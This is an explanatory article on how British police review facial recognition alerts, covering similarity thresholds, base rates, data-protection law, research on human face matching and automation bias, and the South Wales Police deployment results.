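# How police officers review live and retrospective facial recognition matches

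## What a match is and what the reviewing officer decides

Facial recognition software estimates how similar the faces in two pictures are. British police use it mainly in two ways. For live facial recognition, officers mount cameras on a van, a lamp-post or a street sign, and the software compares the faces of people walking past with a watchlist, a small set of photographs the force has chosen for that deployment. For retrospective facial recognition, officers already have a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV or a phone, and the software searches a large store of identified photographs, called the gallery, for similar faces. In both cases, police call the picture of the person they want to identify the probe image. Every force in England and Wales runs retrospective searches, with thousands a month in total, according to the government's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Guide*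 (2025).

In both live and retrospective use, the software suggests a possible match, and a police officer or member of police staff decides what to do with it. Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018) therefore proposed calling the technology "assisted" facial recognition in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition*. It is harder to say how much the human decision adds, but this depends partly on what the software shows the reviewer.

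### From a face to a score

The software first finds a face in the picture, then extracts its features and expresses them as a set of numbers called a biometric template. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for forces in England and Wales, explains that the search runs on these templates, not the photographs themselves. Each algorithm makes its own kind of template, so a force that changes its algorithm has to make new templates from the original photographs.

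Comparing two templates produces a similarity score. In the systems tested in London and South Wales, the score ran from 0 to 1, with a higher number meaning a closer likeness. A live system alerts officers only when a passer-by's score against someone on the watchlist is above a set threshold. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) records that the London threshold was 0.55, the manufacturer's recommended setting. The two University of Essex researchers observed the last six of the force's ten test deployments.

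An invented example shows what the threshold does. Suppose 1,000 people walk past a camera, and five of them are on the watchlist. Those five score 0.82, 0.71, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.54 against their own photographs. Five strangers who resemble somebody on the list score 0.63, 0.59, 0.57, 0.56 and 0.52. The other 990 people score low.

| Threshold | Listed people found | Listed people missed | False alerts |
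|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.62 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.62 flags three fewer strangers but misses one more listed person. No threshold flags all five listed people without also flagging a stranger, because the software gave one stranger a higher similarity score (0.63) than one of the listed people (0.60).

The College measures accuracy with two rates. The true recognition rate is the share of listed people walking past who trigger a correct alert, and the false alert rate is the share of all people walking past who trigger a false one. At a threshold of 0.55, the invented system has a true recognition rate of 80 per cent and a false alert rate of 0.4 per cent. Despite the low false alert rate, four of the eight alerts the reviewing officer sees that afternoon are wrong. Fussey and Murray, in *Policing Uses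 of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, object to dividing by the whole crowd because the large denominator draws attention away from the people the system flags.

A score of 0.63 measures how alike two faces are. It does not mean there is a 63 per cent chance that they belong to one person, because that chance also depends on who is in the street. If all five listed people stayed at home, the strangers' scores would not change and a threshold of 0.55 would still produce four alerts, but all four would be false. Real scores can mislead in the same way. On one day of the London trials, in Romford, an alert at 0.56 was correct and an alert at 0.60 was wrong.

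A retrospective search ranks photographs by similarity score. The South Wales system compared a probe image with about 450,000 custody photographs and returned up to 200, the most similar first. Unless a system also applies a minimum score, it returns candidates even when the person in the probe image is not in the gallery. The reviewer therefore sees the most similar faces the police hold, which may not include the right one.

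### The live sequence

Fussey and Murray set out the intended order of events in London as alert, adjudication, engagement, identity check and action. The alert appeared on a screen in a control room, usually inside a van, with the camera's picture and the watchlist photograph. An operator, ideally someone with training or a member of the intelligence team, compared the two and accepted or discarded the match, a step police call adjudication. If the operator accepted it, the control room radioed a description to an intervention team nearby. The team looked for the person, explained that an alert had occurred and asked for a name. Most people showed an identity document, and the officers had a mobile fingerprint scanner for the others. The officers arrested the person or let them go only after that check.

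The College now divides the work differently, defining adjudication as a task for an engagement officer, who may go on to approach the person. The system's operator helps as needed. The officer has to consider conditions that could have affected the comparison, such as glare, rain, a head covering or a passer-by looking down. A Metropolitan Police leaflet for the public describes the same arrangement, with an officer at the scene deciding whether to speak to the person. The officer can therefore look at the person's face as well as the two pictures, but may also be judging the likeness while already preparing to act on it.

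The time available to review a live match depends on how quickly the person walks past the officers. At Stratford, in east London, officers stood beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them, so the matched person was already passing them within a few seconds of an alert. Placing officers further away gives the operator more time to assess the match, but the person also has more time to disappear into a crowd.

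When the reviewing officer wrongly accepts a match, the police stop the wrong person. The Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests following live deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, and ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Eight of the ten people wrongly matched were black, and officers stopped six of the ten. A stop can be much worse than polite questioning. In the Romford trial, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old schoolboy whom the system had wrongly matched.

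An officer who wrongly rejects a match lets a wanted person walk away, and usually nobody finds out. Fussey and Murray point out that this makes errors hard to count, because an officer may decide that the system is wrong when it is right. The College uses "false alert" when an operator rejects a match from the images alone, and "confirmed false alert" when an officer has engaged the person and established that they are somebody else. The South Wales evaluation used "confirmed" more loosely, basing its "confirmed" true and false positives on the decisions that operators wrote in their logbooks. In the stricter sense, a match is verified only once someone has checked the person's identity.

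### The retrospective sequence

After a crime, the investigating officer obtains a picture, known as the probe image, and asks for a search. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document* requires a submission form before a trained user loads the image. The software detects the faces in it, and if there are several, the user picks the one the form covers. The software then makes a template of that face, compares it with the gallery and returns a ranked list of potential matches with their scores. The user decides whether any of them is "viable" and whether to send it to the officer in charge of the case.

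The investigating officer receives the match as a lead. South Wales Police classified such results as intelligence, and the government's accessible guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, describes the investigating officer making additional checks and then following the usual process. If this leads to an arrest, the arresting officer may not have seen the other candidates or know how hard the reviewer found the choice.

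In the first half of 2025, the Metropolitan Police ran 7,745 retrospective searches and passed 3,147 matches to investigating officers, or roughly two matches for every five searches, according to *MPS Retrospective Facial Recognition*, its statement of the legal basis for the searches. Reviewers thought these matches were worth passing on, but the figures don't show how many were correct.

Davies and colleagues call this the "slow-time" use of the technology. The reviewer does not have to decide before someone disappears into a crowd, so there is time to enlarge the pictures, go back over the list or ask a colleague. Mistakes also have different consequences. A wrong lead wastes some detective work if later checks expose it, but if they don't, an innocent person may face arrest for an offence in a place they have never visited. A reviewer who misses the right face may leave an offender unidentified.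 The Metropolitan Police describe a case of indecent exposure in which CCTV was the only evidence and there was no obvious suspect. The investigators thought they might never have identified the man who was later convicted without the search.

### What "on the balance of probability" asks

In the London trials, the operator had to judge whether a match was credible "on the balance of probability", the civil standard of proof, which means more likely than not. This is a low bar for stopping people. Even an operator who applied it perfectly would send officers to stop people who were each 51 per cent likely to be the right person, and would be wrong about nearly half of them.

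To apply the test, the operator also needs to know what share of alerts are correct, which the two pictures don't show and the operator seldom knows. In the invented example, half the alerts are correct at a threshold of 0.55, so a moderate resemblance is enough to make a correct match more likely than not. On a day when hardly anyone from the watchlist comes past, most alerts are false, and the same resemblance should persuade the operator much less.

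In practice, officers' judgements did not always fit "credible" or "non-credible". Fussey and Murray had to count an alert as credible whenever officers decided to intercept the person, even if the officers still disagreed about whether the faces matched. The College's current definition is closer to this practice because the officer decides on an action, namely whether "to engage further" with the individual. An officer who doubts a match can still reasonably decide to engage, because asking for a name is a quick way to check, although the person stopped may find this more of an imposition than the officer does.

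None of these judgements settles whether the police may arrest someone. To arrest without a warrant in England and Wales, an officer generally needs reasonable grounds to suspect the person of an offence and to believe that the arrest is necessary. Suspicion can fall short of "more likely than not", so the arrest decision differs from the reviewer's mainly in its subject, not in the certainty it requires. The reviewer judges whether two pictures show the same person, while the arresting officer considers what that person may have done. How far a match supports an arrest depends on the watchlist entry. If a court has issued a warrant, the officer mainly has to establish identity. If the entry is out of date, even a correct match may not justify any action. At Romford, the system correctly picked out a man whose case the courts had already dealt with, and officers took no action.

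An alert is even further from proof in a criminal court, where a jury has to be sure of guilt. Code D, a code of practice under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, governs how police obtain identification evidence. Even super-recognisers, officers who are unusually good at recognising faces, have an uncertain standing in court. Fussey and Murray report that after one prosecution collapsed over such an officer's flawed evidence, the Forensic Science Regulator concluded that the work lacked a satisfactory basis as forensic science. An operator's review of an alert takes only a few seconds and has a much more limited purpose. At the London briefings, officers were told never to treat an alert alone as establishing a match and to make further checks.

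### Why the law wants a person there

At the time of the trials, section 49 of the Data Protection Act 2018 barred police forces from taking "a significant decision based solely on automated processing" unless the law required or authorised it. A decision was significant if it had an adverse legal effect on the person or significantly affected them. An arrest plainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a short conversation in the street does. Section 49 did not specify how much a human had to do before a decision stopped being solely automated, so it was open to dispute whether an officer who approved every alert at a glance did enough.

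The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced sections 49 and 50 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* with sections 50A to 50D, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules are looser for ordinary personal data, because a force may leave a significant decision to a machine if it tells the person about the decision and gives them the means to make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention.

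Facial recognition falls under a stricter rule. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* treats it as sensitive processing, and the old ban on wholly automated decisions still largely applies to significant decisions based even partly on such processing. The exceptions are explicit consent and decisions that the law requires or authorises. Where an exception applies, a force may set the safeguards aside if it needs to, for instance to avoid prejudicing the detection of crime, provided that it reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. Human review might therefore come only after the decision. It is less certain whether the police's common-law powers, on which the courts allowed forces to rely in the *Bridges* litigation, would authorise a wholly automated stop.

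The Surveillance Camera Code of Practice of 2013 called for human intervention before any decision that affects an individual, and the Surveillance Camera Commissioner repeated the requirement for police facial recognition in 2019. Under the College of Policing's guidance, trained staff review live alerts, and the Metropolitan Police has promised that a person will always review a retrospective match. One reviewer is enough to meet these requirements, although the European Union's AI Act in principle requires two.

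"Meaningful" is harder to define. Parliament specified only one factor for judging it, how far profiling produced the decision, and gave the Secretary of State power to make regulations on which cases qualify. The London trials show why the word needs a clearer definition. A person reviewed the alerts from the start, but nobody rejected one until midway through the third deployment that Fussey and Murray observed.

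## Comparing two unfamiliar faces

Psychologists call the reviewing officer's task unfamiliar face matching, because the officer does not know the person in either picture. They can measure how well people do it more accurately than a police force can, because an experimenter knows whether each pair shows the same person. People are often surprised at how badly they do on these tests.

### Why strangers are hard to match

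Most people can recognise a friend in a blurred photograph or wearing a hat, because they have seen that face in many lights and moods and know how much it varies. With a stranger, they have only the images in front of them. A change of lighting, expression or camera angle can make two pictures of the same face look rather different, and the viewer can't easily tell which differences come from the person and which from the camera. *Face matching in a long task* (2015) calls the task "image-bound" for this reason. Psychologists know much less about how people compare unfamiliar faces, and according to *Understanding face matching* (2022), they have made little progress towards a theory of it.

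The Glasgow Face Matching Test is the usual measure of how well people compare unfamiliar faces. Its short version has 40 pairs of photographs, half showing the same person and half showing two different people. The photographs were taken a few minutes apart with different cameras. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The 194 people whose results serve as the norm averaged 81.3 per cent, so they got nearly one pair in five wrong, under better conditions than any street camera will provide. People score lower on harder tests. Ordinary observers averaged between 66 and 68 per cent in the three experiments of *Individual differences in the detection, matching and memory of faces* (2018).

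### Experience and training

People who compare faces for a living also make mistakes. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 49 officers at the Sydney passport office who had spent an average of more than eight years in the job. In the first test, students posing as applicants walked up to the desks of 30 officers, who had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph on a laptop showed the student in front of them. The students could not see the screen, so their behaviour could not reveal the answer. The officers wrongly rejected 6 per cent of the valid photographs and accepted 14 per cent of those that showed somebody else.

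This test was easier than the real job. The valid photographs were only days old, and the experimenters had to choose each "impostor" from 17 students of the same sex, whereas a real impostor can look for a passport whose owner resembles him.

Two years later the researchers gave 27 officers and 38 students pairs of photographs to compare at their own pace. The two groups together correctly accepted only 70.9 per cent of the pairs of the same person and correctly rejected 89.4 per cent of the pairs of different people. The officers took much longer than the students but did better in only one of the four conditions, when matching a new photograph of someone to that person's official identity photograph. On the Glasgow test, officers averaged 79.2 per cent, slightly below the public norm, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

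Officers with long service did no better than recent recruits on any of the three tests. White and colleagues suspect this is because passport officers rarely find out whether they were right, for example when they have accepted an impostor's passport.

Ordinary training hasn't helped much either. All but three of the Sydney officers had taken a short course that taught them to break a face into parts and compare each one. In Britain, Reuben Moreton tested a two-day face-matching course on police trainees for his 2021 thesis and found no improvement in accuracy, according to a summary by the Open University. He also found some evidence that the course made the weaker trainees more willing to declare a match, which would make them worse at catching the software's mistakes. White and colleagues see more promise in telling trainees after each pair whether they were right, although the gains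 so far are modest.

### Selecting people who are good at it

Individual scores vary widely around the averages. Some of the Sydney officers got every pair right on a test, while others scored below 70 per cent. These differences persist when people repeat the same test, so White and colleagues argue that an employer would gain more by choosing staff for their ability than by sending everyone on a course.

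Two groups do much better than average. Forensic facial examiners compare images for investigations and courts, usually after long training. Super-recognisers owe their skill mostly to natural ability. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) compared both groups with students on a difficult test with photographs showing the body as well as the face. Super-recognisers got 97 per cent right, examiners 90 per cent and students 82 per cent. But only seven super-recognisers took part, and their lead over the examiners was not statistically significant.

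Examiners and super-recognisers also express uncertainty differently. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) asked both groups to rate pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from "different" to "same". Examiners used the whole scale and agreed with one another more often, while super-recognisers tended to give highly confident answers. In both groups, the more confident people were also more accurate, so a supervisor could treat an expert's doubt as a sign that the answer is more likely to be wrong. But a police force that wants its reviewers to say "I can't tell from this picture" may prefer the examiners' approach.

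The Metropolitan Police took an early interest in super-recognisers. Davis (2020), in *CCTV and the super-recognisers*, reports that his team tested some of a group of about 25 officers in April 2011, and that several performed as well as the super-recognisers psychologists had already described. One officer spotted a robber in a busy high street 18 months after seeing him in a poor-quality video. He relied on memory for faces, which White and colleagues note only weakly predicts skill at matching two faces on a screen. In the London live trials, Fussey and Murray found super-recognisers working mainly in the street teams, while other officers did the matching in the control room.

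The Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report 2017* gives three reasons for not counting super-recognisers' work as forensic science. Super-recognisers generally work inside an operational police unit, with nothing to ensure their independence. They study photographs of known suspects before watching footage of unknown people, without safeguards against bias. Nobody has scientifically validated how they match photographs against CCTV or established their error rate. The Regulator, who sets quality standards for forensic evidence, accepted that the work might have "investigative value".

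Researchers who favour selection can partly answer the last objection, because a force can test each officer and record the errors. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023) tested police super-recognisers this way, using photographs often taken years apart and wrong options that facial recognition software had picked as lookalikes. Such a test measures how well an officer compares photographs, but not how well the officer searches hours of CCTV. Ability also doesn't make an officer independent or stop a suspect's photograph from influencing what the officer sees next. The police would have to deal with those objections by changing how the work is organised.

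Selection also depends on the test used. Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021), in *When two fields collide*, criticise researchers for defining and identifying super-recognisers inconsistently. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) found that people with higher scores on a well-known test of face memory were no more accurate at the experiment's task, and it warns against selecting anyone on a single result. A sensible test for reviewing matches would use pairs of faces that the force's own software has confused.

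### What makes the comparison harder

People match faces less accurately when they have little time and as a session goes on, according to Fysh and Bindemann (2018) in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*. Tired viewers become worse at noticing that two faces belong to different people, which means a reviewing officer accepts more false alerts late in a shift. *Face matching in a long task* reports that neither making people rest nor moving them to another desk kept their accuracy up.

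Old photographs mostly cause missed matches, where someone decides that two pictures of the same person show different people. As people age, they look less like their old photographs, but no more like any particular stranger. White and colleagues offer this as the reason their participants rejected so many correct pairs. An old watchlist picture may therefore lead officers to let the person they are looking for walk past.

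Poor images can cause either kind of error, by making two strangers indistinguishable or two pictures of one person look quite unlike. The UK government's since-archived guidance for prosecutors and investigators, *Forensic Image Comparison and Interpretation Evidence* (2016), explains that CCTV cameras usually film people from above, whereas custody photographs are taken straight on. Compression removes fine detail to save storage space, and enlarging the picture cannot restore it. A small or badly lit face may leave only the general shape of the nose and mouth, which many people share.

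Viewers also tend to be worse at telling apart faces from racial groups with which they have less experience, which psychologists call the other-race effect. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, note that people and algorithms both confuse faces of the same sex, age and race. If software wrongly matches two young black men, an officer who has known few black people may struggle to notice the error. A human check is most useful when the officer and the software make different mistakes, but in this case they may make the same mistake.

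### When wrong matches are rare

Most experiments use equal numbers of matching and mismatching pairs. But at a border, nearly everyone carries their own passport, and an officer may go a long time without seeing an impostor. Participants in a study by Papesh and Goldinger (2014) missed about half of the mismatches when these were rare and about a quarter when they were common, according to Mueller and colleagues (2024) in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. Psychologists call this rise in missed mismatches the low-prevalence effect.

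Later work has not always found that the frequency of mismatches affects performance. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) cites two other studies in which it made no significant difference. Several studies did find that people require less likeness to say "same" when most pairs match.

Accepting matches more readily can be sensible when most pairs show the same person, because it can reduce the total number of errors. For example, if ten of 100 pairs are mismatches, a strict reviewer might wrongly accept two of the ten and wrongly reject 18 of the 90 true matches, making 20 errors. A lenient reviewer might wrongly accept five mismatches and wrongly reject five true matches, making ten errors. But if police stop an innocent person after every wrong match, the lower total is not obviously an improvement, because the lenient reviewer accepts more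 than twice as many mismatches.

A better algorithm could therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch, because reviewers learn to expect a correct match. Software can also counteract this problem by flagging mismatches. Mueller and colleagues showed people a series of face pairs, 10 per cent of which were mismatches, along with a system's output as either a similarity score or a yes-or-no answer. The system was always right and helped people find the rare mismatches, but they were still less accurate than the system alone.

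### When the software has already answered

A reviewing officer always knows from the alert that the software has matched the two faces. The officer may then accept the match because the software produced it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

In three experiments, Fysh and Bindemann asked people whether pairs of faces showed the same person, and put a label on the screen beside each pair. The label was right for 60 per cent of pairs, wrong for 20 per cent and "unresolved" for the other 20 per cent. People did better when the label was right and worse when it was wrong, even when the researchers had told them to ignore it. The labels came from an imaginary algorithm, so the experiments can't show whether people and software together would beat software alone. Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the labels might draw attention away from the faces.

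Howard and colleagues tested that explanation. They gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper survey with 12 difficult pairs of faces, and excluded 33 people who had misjudged pairs of celebrities included as a check. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, with one group believing that a computer had made the decision and the other that a human had. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of the people who saw labels and "different people" for the other half, so the labels contained no useful information.

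| Label beside the pair | Same-person pairs judged "same" | Different-person pairs judged "same" | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer. Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs that people call "same", and *F* the share of different-person pairs that they call "same". The function *z* turns each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

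*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means that someone separates matches from mismatches better, and a higher *c* means that they need more likeness before saying "same". If labels distracted people from the faces, *d′* should fall. It fell slightly with the "same person" label, but chance could explain the drop. However, *c* clearly moved with the label. People seemed to see the faces about as well as before but to accept a weaker likeness.

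The volunteers judged 25 per cent of pairs of strangers to be the same person after reading "same person", compared with 17 per cent after reading "different people". A police reviewer who behaved like them would accept eight more wrong matches in every 100 such pairs. The difference between reading "same person" and having no label was smaller, at six in 100, and less certain. Labels made a statistically significant difference to six of the 12 pairs. Labels attributed to a computer and to a person had almost identical effects, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face than a computer's.

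The algorithm's label influences people more when the comparison is harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the algorithm when the faces were masked. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports the same effect for hurried decisions. Both conditions can arise in live deployments.

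In a retrospective search, the software gives each face a score, and the reviewer may also know something about the people. Stewart and Kukucka tested the effect of both in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025). They asked 149 people to act as facial examiners and compare a picture of an offender with three candidates. In one task, they randomly gave each candidate a high, medium or low confidence score. In the other, they randomly described each candidate as having committed similar crimes, having been in prison at the time of the crime or having served in the military. None of the candidates was the offender, so every identification was a mistake. Both the scores and the personal details influenced people's decisions.

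A detective can properly use personal details to rule out a man, for example because he was in prison on the day of the crime. But his imprisonment has no bearing on how much his face resembles the one in the picture. If knowing about it changes the reviewer's judgement of the likeness, the detective may count the same fact twice, once as background and once as an apparently independent comparison of faces.

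### Whether a reviewer improves on the software

People match faces better with help from a good system. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) gave members of the public a simulated facial recognition system whose answers they could accept or overrule. The system's help improved their performance, with effect sizes of 0.73 to 1.46 (0.8 is conventionally considered large). But they consistently did worse than the system would have done alone. They missed many of its errors and overruled many of its correct answers. This happened even when the researchers made the system fail only on the easiest pairs, which more than 89 per cent of people normally get right.

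It is hard for a reviewer to improve on very accurate software. Suppose the software gives the right answer for 95 of 100 pairs. If a reviewer corrects three of its five errors but also overrules six of its 95 correct answers, the final score is 92. To improve on the software, this reviewer would have to overrule no more than two correct answers, and few of the people in these experiments are that reliable.

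Now suppose the same reviewer sees 100 alerts, half of them false. The reviewer catches three in five of the false alerts, or 30, and wrongly rejects about three correct ones, the same rate as before. This raises the number of right answers from 50 to 77. So reviewers could still improve accuracy in a live deployment with many false alerts, even though they made a good system less accurate in the laboratory. The laboratory finding does suggest that their benefit shrinks as the software improves.

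Even the second calculation is probably too optimistic, because software raises an alert when two faces look alike, which makes its false alerts harder to recognise as mismatches than random pairs of strangers. In White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, untrained people made errors on more than half of the candidate lists that real software produced, and passport officers who used the software every day did no better.

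One way to avoid this is to have the person and the software judge separately and a third party combine their answers. Howard and colleagues cite work by Phillips and colleagues (2018) in which this arrangement improved accuracy. The reviewer would have to judge the pair before seeing the software's answer, which is difficult when the alert is the only reason the reviewer is looking at the pair.

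### How far volunteers resemble officers

Most people in the deference experiments were volunteers who faced no consequences for mistakes, whereas an officer's mistake can lead to a wrongful stop or a missed suspect. These higher stakes may not make officers more careful.

There is little sign that police officers are better than the volunteers at matching unfamiliar faces. The Sydney passport officers took longer than students and were hardly more accurate, since extra effort helps only if the pictures contain useful detail. *Face masks and fake masks* (2024) lists police officers among the professionals who match unfamiliar faces poorly. The volunteers' error rates are therefore a fair guide to how an officer not selected for ability would do with the same images.

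The stakes could make officers either more or less likely to defer to the system. An officer who fears missing a wanted man has a reason to accept doubtful matches, while one who fears a complaint has a reason to reject them. Familiarity with the system may also matter. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) found that people trusted a simulated system more after working with it, and suggests that professionals who use one regularly might trust it more than novices do. It also found that people who did well with the system's help tended to be good at matching faces already, which is another reason to choose reviewers by ability.

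Police officers also have information that participants in the experiments don't. They may notice that the person in the street is much too tall, and they can ask for a name. When they stop someone, they usually learn within minutes whether the match was right. Passport officers lack this kind of feedback. But police officers get it only for the matches they accept, so an officer who rejects too many correct alerts may keep thinking the software is worse than it is.

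Settling the matter would require testing officers on their own equipment with matches already known to be correct or incorrect. Reports on operational tests of live systems have not included the human operators' accuracy, according to written evidence to the UK Parliament.

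## Preparing a live deployment

The decisions police make before they switch the cameras on largely determine how many alerts an operator has to judge and how many of those are wrong. Police choose the location, the people on the watchlist, the photographs of those people and the threshold for an alert. South Wales Police changed all of these between May 2017 and March 2018, while researchers from Cardiff University observed. The effect of the force's early choices on its operators is fairly clear, but it is harder to tell which of the later changes helped most.

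### The Cardiff evaluation

Davies and colleagues spent about 37 hours watching officers and staff operate the live system. They downloaded the system's alert records and compared them with the logbooks in which operators wrote whether they thought each match was right. They surveyed the operators after the first big deployment. Towards the end, the researchers put their own photographs on a watchlist and walked past the cameras.

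South Wales Police funded the study, according to the university's catalogue entry for Davies and colleagues. The Home Office had made an independent evaluation a condition of its grant for the system. The funding doesn't seem to have deterred the researchers from criticising both the force and its supplier, NEC. But they depended on the police for the logbooks, and for one event, an Elvis festival in Porthcawl, they had only the results the force sent them.

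The software dates from 2017, so its error rates are a poor guide to systems on sale now. The evaluation is more useful for understanding how thresholds, photographs and crowds affect an operator's work, because someone has to choose these for any live system.

The evaluation's "true positives" rest on the operators' judgement, not on identity checks, so they are better described as credible than as correct.

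### The Champions League final

The first major deployment covered four days around the Champions League football final in Cardiff in June 2017. The force put cameras on vans and at fixed points, including the airport and the central railway station. More than 310,000 people were in the city on the day of the final.

Officers loaded about 1,200 photographs onto the watchlists. Most were custody photographs, which police take in controlled conditions, but they came from British, Spanish, Italian and other police forces and varied greatly in quality. Others came from social media or surveillance. People in the pictures often smiled, squinted or held their heads at an angle, which changes the apparent shape of a face and so affects the software's analysis. The force set the threshold at 0.55, as NEC recommended.

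Over the four days, the system raised 2,632 alerts, of which operators judged 78 (3 per cent) credible. The deployment led to one arrest. The force's own figures, reported in the BBC's *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*, were slightly different, with 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 (93 per cent) were wrong. The article also quotes the chief constable as saying that nobody was wrongly arrested.

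Much of this workload came from the low threshold. More than 1,600 of the alerts scored 0.57 or less, so a threshold of 0.58 would have removed about three in five alerts, though it might also have removed some credible ones. Davies and colleagues found no clear link at this event between an alert's score and the operator's decision, because there were so few credible alerts to compare.

Bad photographs explain many of the other alerts. Excluding a "blue" watchlist of police officers, which the force had added as a test, 15 people accounted for more than a quarter of all alerts. Thirteen of them had photographs taken outside controlled conditions. Removing little more than 1 per cent of the photographs could have cut the operators' work by a quarter.

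Even custody-style pictures could cause repeated alerts. Five people on the blue list, all with such pictures, produced 44 per cent of its alerts, and operators recorded none of these alerts as correct. But many of the blue-list pictures that caused repeated alerts showed glasses, facial hair, a smile or a tilted head.

### The later deployments

After the final, the force used only good custody photographs and began a programme to improve the ones it took. It raised the threshold to 0.60 for the Elvis festival in September, where the system produced only 18 alerts in two days. It then lowered the threshold to 0.57 for a boxing match in October, kept it there for the autumn rugby internationals, and raised it to 0.59 for the Six Nations in early 2018.

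NEC also supplied a new algorithm. The force tried it on one laptop at the boxing match and was using it on all its laptops by the autumn rugby. *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, by Fussey, Davies and Innes, adds results from several smaller deployments to those in the original evaluation. The table gives known thresholds in brackets.

| Event | Algorithm | People on watchlist | Alerts | Judged credible |
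|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League, four days (0.55) | Old | About 1,200 | 2,632 | 78 (3%) |
| Elvis festival, two days (0.60) | Old | 472 | 18 | 11 (61%) |
| Cardiff city centre, October | Old | 616 | 20 | 9 (45%) |
| Boxing match (0.57) | Mostly old | 608 | 60 | 5 (8%) |
| Autumn rugby, four matches (0.57) | New | 502 to 1,261 | 91 | 13 (14%) |
| Kasabian concert | New | 442 | 7 | 3 (43%) |
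| Liam Gallagher concert | New | 41 | 6 | 6 (100%) |
| Cardiff city centre, December | New | 920 | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Swansea city centre, December | New | 923 | 3 | 3 (100%) |
| Royal visit | New | 9 | 0 | – |
| Six Nations rugby, three matches (0.59) | New | 801 to 873 | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| Stereophonics concert | New | 576 | 5 | 0 |

Operators received far fewer alerts at the later events and accepted a larger share of them, though not necessarily correctly. For the Six Nations, the force introduced logbooks with space to record what happened after an operator accepted a match. Of the 22 accepted matches, five led to an arrest after officers confirmed the person's identity, and seven led officers to stop the wrong person. The others had no clear outcome. Operators had judged 46 per cent of the 48 alerts to be correct, but officers are known to have confirmed only five, or about one in ten.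 The number of arrests is also uncertain, because Davies and colleagues give it as five in one place and two in another.

Operators often failed to record a decision. At the boxing match, 16 of the 60 alerts had no clear result in the logs. The evaluation's summary lists 2,755 "false positives" across all events, but this figure appears to include several hundred alerts with no recorded decision.

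Some photographs also kept causing false alerts. At the boxing match, one woman's rather old picture wrongly matched nine people, both men and women. At the autumn rugby, five watchlist entries together produced 19 wrong matches. These pictures did not look especially bad, and Davies and colleagues suspect that the software tends to confuse some people's faces with others. Engineers call such people "lambs".

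### Why the improvement has no single cause

Davies and colleagues attribute the rise from 3 per cent to 46 per cent to the new algorithm and to operators' growing familiarity with the settings. But the force had also changed the threshold, the photographs, the watchlists and the number of faces the system tried to process. The researchers also changed how they counted, leaving the blue watchlist out of their results after the Champions League because operators had stopped recording its alerts properly.

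With better photographs and a threshold of 0.60, 61 per cent of the old algorithm's alerts at the Elvis festival seemed credible, compared with only 14 per cent of the new algorithm's at the autumn rugby. The best evidence for the new algorithm comes from the boxing match, where both ran on the same camera feeds. The new one repeatedly raised alerts that the old one missed, and it continued to find faces for longer as the light faded. But the force kept moving the laptop between sites, so this was not a controlled comparison.

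The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the size of the crowd. Suppose that ten people on a watchlist walk past the cameras, and the system recognises eight of them. It also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 other passers-by. In a crowd of 4,000, it produces two false alerts, so eight of its ten alerts are correct. In a crowd of 100,000, it produces 50 false alerts, so only eight of its 58 alerts (14 per cent) are correct, even though the software works equally well in both crowds. This may be why the big sporting events in the table did worse than most of the smaller ones.

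The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* makes a similar point, that the number of false alerts depends greatly on how many people the system processes and less on the size of the watchlist. It advises a false alert rate of 0.1 per cent or lower in most circumstances. A commander who expects 100,000 people should therefore plan for up to 100 false alerts, even if the system meets that standard.

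It is also unclear how much the higher thresholds improved the remaining alerts. At the rugby matches, operators accepted a larger share of alerts as the scores rose, which suggests that higher-scoring alerts were better. But the operators could see the scores, and Fussey and colleagues observed that the scores influenced them even though their trainers had told them to ignore the numbers. Small changes to the threshold did affect the workload. At the Six Nations, nearly half of the alerts with a recorded decision scored 0.59 or 0.60, so a threshold of 0.61 would have removed them.

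### What the equipment could handle

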